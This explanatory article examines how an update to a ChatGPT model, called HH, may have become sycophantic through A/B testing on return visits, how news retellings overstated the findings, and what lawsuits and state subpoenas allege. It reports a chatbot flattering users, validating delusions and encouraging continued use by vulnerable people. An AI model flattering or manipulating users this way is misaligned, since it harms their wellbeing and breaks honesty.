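Training on users' choices between two answers can supply up to one bit of information per choice, and the Journal's sources described millions of such choices. A chatbot's manner includes many habits, such as when it praises people, asks a question or admits that it doesn't know. An A/B test with five candidates can't specify all of these habits and can only pick one of the combinations that training has already produced.

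On this argument, training made HH sycophantic and the A/B test failed to screen it out, which fits OpenAI's own explanation. But the choice between candidates can still do harm. If one of five candidates flatters people far more than the others and comes first for that reason, the 2.3 bits in that choice are enough to release it to hundreds of millions of people.

Choosing repeatedly has a larger effect than choosing once. In the earlier example with 100,000 people per version, picking the best of five raised the true return rate by 0.31 points. If each winner became the starting point for five new candidates that varied just as much, ten rounds would add about three points. Animal breeders select in a similar way, and they get large changes without designing any of them. Ten rounds of choosing among five candidates supply only about 23 bits of information, but every round favours whatever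 brings people back.

The gains would probably shrink as the easy improvements ran out. But engineers learn from the results, so if the warmer version wins twice, they are likely to make the next candidates even warmer. Testing more candidates more often would strengthen this effect, while a sycophancy test or an objection that can block a release would limit it. A company could also have software write many small variations of a chatbot's instructions, test each on users and keep the ones with the highest return rates. Selecting for return visits would then differ little in practice from training for them.

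## How the findings were retold, and what lawsuits and subpoenas have added

Less than three months after the Times investigation, The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* summarized it as suggesting that OpenAI had "systematically optimized ChatGPT for maximum user retention". That would mean a sustained effort to raise the return rate, whereas in the Times, Hill and Valentino-DeVries had described one A/B test, in which people came back to HH more often, and one decision, in which "performance metrics" outweighed the tone team's doubts.

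The wording had started to change earlier, in The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* and in *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, a post on Slashdot, where readers discuss news summaries. The left-hand column gives the original wording, which the Khaleej Times and other papers reprinted.

| The Times | The retelling | What changed |
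|---|---|---|
| Return rates were "an important measuring stick" | "the key success metrics" (The Decoder, first article) | One measure among several became the main one |
| The same phrase | "the decisive success metrics" (The Decoder, February 2026) | The measure now settled decisions |
| Users preferred HH's responses and were likelier to return daily | HH became the favourite "because users returned more frequently" (The Decoder) | Users' preference for the responses dropped out |
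| Model Behavior said that HH felt off | The team "warned against the release" (The Decoder) | An impression became a recommendation |
| "performance metrics won out over vibes" | Staff "were overruled when A/B testing showed users kept coming back" (Slashdot) | Return visits became the reason |
| The same sentence | Management approved HH "to prioritize engagement metrics" (The Decoder) | An outcome became a motive |

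Some of these changes are fair. "Overruled" is a reasonable word for what happened to the testers, since OpenAI has admitted releasing HH despite their doubts. The change of motive matters more. Managers may have picked HH because they took its good results to mean it was a better product, whereas in The Decoder's version they picked it for the sake of engagement. The Times reported that OpenAI was under general commercial pressure, but not what the people who approved HH wanted.

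The Times made these readings easier. It wrote that OpenAI had turned a dial that made usage go up, and near the end it said of bringing people back, "That metric still matters, maybe more than ever." As evidence, it gave the October goal for daily active users, which is a different measure. But the Times also wrote in its first paragraph that the company had destabilized people "inadvertently". One Slashdot reader's comment omitted that word and said that, according to the story, OpenAI "did the wrong thing with wide open eyes".

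### Why repetition adds no evidence

Someone who finds the same claim on several sites may feel surer of it. A standard rule of probability shows when they should:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence if the claim is true})}{P(\text{evidence if the claim is false})}$$

Slashdot based its post on the reporters' article, so it would have carried the same summary even if the reporters had misunderstood their sources about HH. The retelling is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds that the claim is true don't change, however many sites repeat the article. Confirmation from a fifth employee who had seen the A/B results would change the odds. If such a person would confirm the claim 80% of the time when it was true and 20% of the time when it was false, one confirmation would multiply the odds by four.

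The Decoder's February article also drew on a Wall Street Journal investigation, which was about training on users' choices between answers. The article moves straight from that training to the Times report on retention. A reader could easily conclude that OpenAI used return visits as a reward in training, which neither newspaper had reported.

### The private lawsuits

In the same article, The Decoder reported that a California judge had decided in early February 2026 to consolidate 13 lawsuits against OpenAI. The lawsuits involved ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide or suffered mental breaks, and at least one who had killed another person. Consolidation lets the court handle the cases together and isn't a finding that any of the claims are true.

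A complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, contains one side's allegations. Lawyers usually write it before discovery, when each side has to hand over relevant documents, so it can be right about a company's motives without containing inside information about them.

Several of the suits came too early to rely on the Times article. Fortune (2025) reported that lawyers filed seven on a Thursday in early November 2025, claiming that OpenAI had released GPT-4o prematurely despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who killed himself in April 2025, had sued in August. Their *First Amended Complaint*, which also came before the article, alleges that ChatGPT displaced the boy's family "in the pursuit of deeper engagement". After the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations,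 but this acknowledgment did not address how the company had chosen its models.

Complaints can repeat one another, as news sites do. Tech Justice Law's *J. Irwin Amended OpenAI Complaint* (2025) and *A. Brooks Amended OpenAI Complaint* (2025) concern two men who developed delusions while using ChatGPT. Both allege, in identical sentences, that OpenAI designed it to be "addictive, deceptive and sycophantic". The same legal organization was behind both complaints, so they count as one source for that allegation.

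Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) comes closer to the subject of return visits, alleging that OpenAI's systems built a psychiatric profile of a man in a manic episode so that GPT-4o could say exactly the right thing "to keep him coming back". This claim is about how the chatbot treated one person. Whether OpenAI compared the return rates of two versions is a separate question.

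### A complaint written after the Times article

Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) dates from June 2026, about half a year after the Times investigation. Kristie Carrier is suing over the death of her daughter Alice, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal who killed herself in July 2025. According to the complaint, Alice expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT about 41 times in a year and a half, and GPT-4o kept inviting her to go on talking even when it gave her a crisis line number.

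The complaint's factual allegations don't mention HH, A/B tests, return rates or Model Behavior. They are based on Alice's chat logs, OpenAI's public posts, news reports, and press accounts of testimony in another case. The lawyers accuse OpenAI of designing GPT-4o to maximize engagement, but by engagement they mostly mean longer sessions and emotional dependence. They infer this aim from what the chatbot wrote and from features such as memory, rather than from any record of what OpenAI measured.

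They do mention the April 2025 update, which they say made GPT-4o even more sycophantic. As an example of the change, they quote a reply in which GPT-4o took Alice's side against her girlfriend's mother. But that reply is from 21 April, three days before OpenAI began releasing HH, so it probably came from GG unless Alice was in the test group. She died more than two months after OpenAI withdrew HH, so her case concerns the versions that people used for much longer.

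The complaint also says that Sam Altman "personally overruled his safety team". This refers to the original launch of GPT-4o in May 2024, when OpenAI allegedly cut safety testing to a week to get ahead of Google. The safety staff wanted more time for tests. The claim is easy to confuse with the HH episode a year later, when Model Behavior, the team responsible for tone, tried the finished update and thought something was wrong with it. Fortune's phrase about a premature release despite internal warnings probably refers to the 2024 launch too.

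Records about HH could still matter to such cases. One of California's tests for a defective product is whether the risks of its design outweigh the benefits, and the Carrier complaint argues that safer designs were feasible. A list of the finalists in an A/B test would show which alternatives OpenAI had ready. The complaint also seeks punitive damages on the ground that OpenAI consciously disregarded users' safety. Written warnings from OpenAI's specialists would help to prove that, provided they concerned a version the person had used.

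### Testimony about other releases

The testimony that Tech Justice Law cites comes from the trial in Musk v. Altman, in which Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, challenged the company's shift to a for-profit business. Helen Toner, a former board member, testified that Altman had decided to launch GPT-4 Turbo, an earlier model, without a review by the company's Deployment Safety Board. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had lied to her about a model's safety review.

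Witnesses give such testimony under oath and under their own names, so in that respect it is better evidence than an anonymous interview. If it is accurate, OpenAI had skipped an internal check before. But Toner lost her board seat in late 2023, well over a year before HH, and the complaint quotes nothing from the trial about return rates.

Court cases can also make internal messages public. The publishers' copyright case against OpenAI has already revealed some of Nick Turley's messages, though the ones reported were about the future of publishing. In the suits over ChatGPT's effects on users, lawyers could obtain the A/B results for HH, the Slack channel on sycophancy and any notes of the release decision through discovery. But companies often persuade judges to keep such documents confidential, so lawyers may see them long before the public does.

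### The June 2026 subpoena

State attorneys general can demand company records before they sue. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reported that New York's attorney general, Letitia James, had served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states. The subpoena covered advertising, health data, the treatment of minors and older people, and internal policies, as well as records on "user engagement and retention" and model sycophancy.

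Those two items could cover most of what the Times left out about HH, including the size of its lead and how much weight managers gave it. The wording might also cover material unrelated to choosing a model, such as emails meant to win back lapsed subscribers. A request for retention records shows that the investigators are interested in the subject, which they may have read about in the newspaper, but not that they have found anything. OpenAI said it took the concerns seriously and intended to "engage constructively" with the attorneys general.

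Tech Times gave the date both as 12 June and as "Friday, June 13", but 13 June 2026 was a Saturday, so the 12th is more likely. Its count of 42 states may also be wrong. In December 2025 a group of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and other AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs, and ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* also put their number at 42. The same coalition may have later issued the subpoena, or Tech Times may have carried over the figure from the letter.

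### The state lawsuits

Florida sued on 1 June 2026, before the subpoena. Its attorney general announced the case in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, accusing the company of suppressing internal safety warnings. In the *Complaint* (2026), the attorney general claims personal knowledge only of OpenAI's and Altman's public statements. He makes every other allegation "upon information and belief", meaning that he thinks it is true but does not claim to know it first-hand.

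That applies to Florida's claim that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep people talking "by any means", because longer use brings in training data and subscriptions. The complaint cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no", and a review of one user's chats by Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who found that ChatGPT had flattered the man in 91% of its messages. Both findings are evidence of how ChatGPT behaved, but a company could produce that behaviour by accident, as OpenAI says it did in April 2025.

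Eight more states sued on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States Accusing ChatGPT of 'Coaching' Children* (2026) called this a joint lawsuit, but according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), each state filed separately in its own courts. The states want penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works, particularly for young people. The allegations have not been proven in court.

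Arizona made the claim closest to the question of return rates. RadarOnline quoted its attorney general, Kris Mayes, as alleging that OpenAI "engineered ChatGPT to maximize compulsive use among minors", partly through a trained tendency to agree. Fox 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud* described the alleged aim as maximizing time spent on ChatGPT. Compulsive users would presumably have a high return rate. But Arizona's claim is about how OpenAI built the product, and proving it would require evidence of intent. An A/B test that HH won would be weak evidence of intent, particularly regarding minors, because the Times didn't report the test users' ages.

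The eight filings also carry less weight than eight separate investigations would, because states have reused each other's wording. Iowa's filing, as quoted in Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*, says that minors have become addicted to "a tool that feigns human compassion to collect their data". Florida had used the same words in June. Idaho's filing and a statement from Arizona's attorney general share most of another sentence, which says the public was misled into thinking OpenAI was a responsible actor. States often coordinate their cases, and there is nothing improper in that, but a second state copying a claim adds no evidence for it.

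OpenAI told the states that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information or productive work, and that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). Laura Zimmerman of Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, answered that ChatGPT can do a student's homework in seconds, so even 15 minutes could affect a child's development. She also doubted that OpenAI knows which of its users are teenagers.

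An average can also hide a few heavy users. If 95 teenagers spent ten minutes a day on ChatGPT and five spent 100 minutes, the average would be 14.5 minutes. And because the figure measures only time spent, it doesn't address a complaint about return visits.

OpenAI also said it had built in protections for children and wanted industry-wide rules. Meta had called for similar rules in August 2026, after agreeing to an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media. If OpenAI settles too, the cases could end before any court has examined how the company chose its models.
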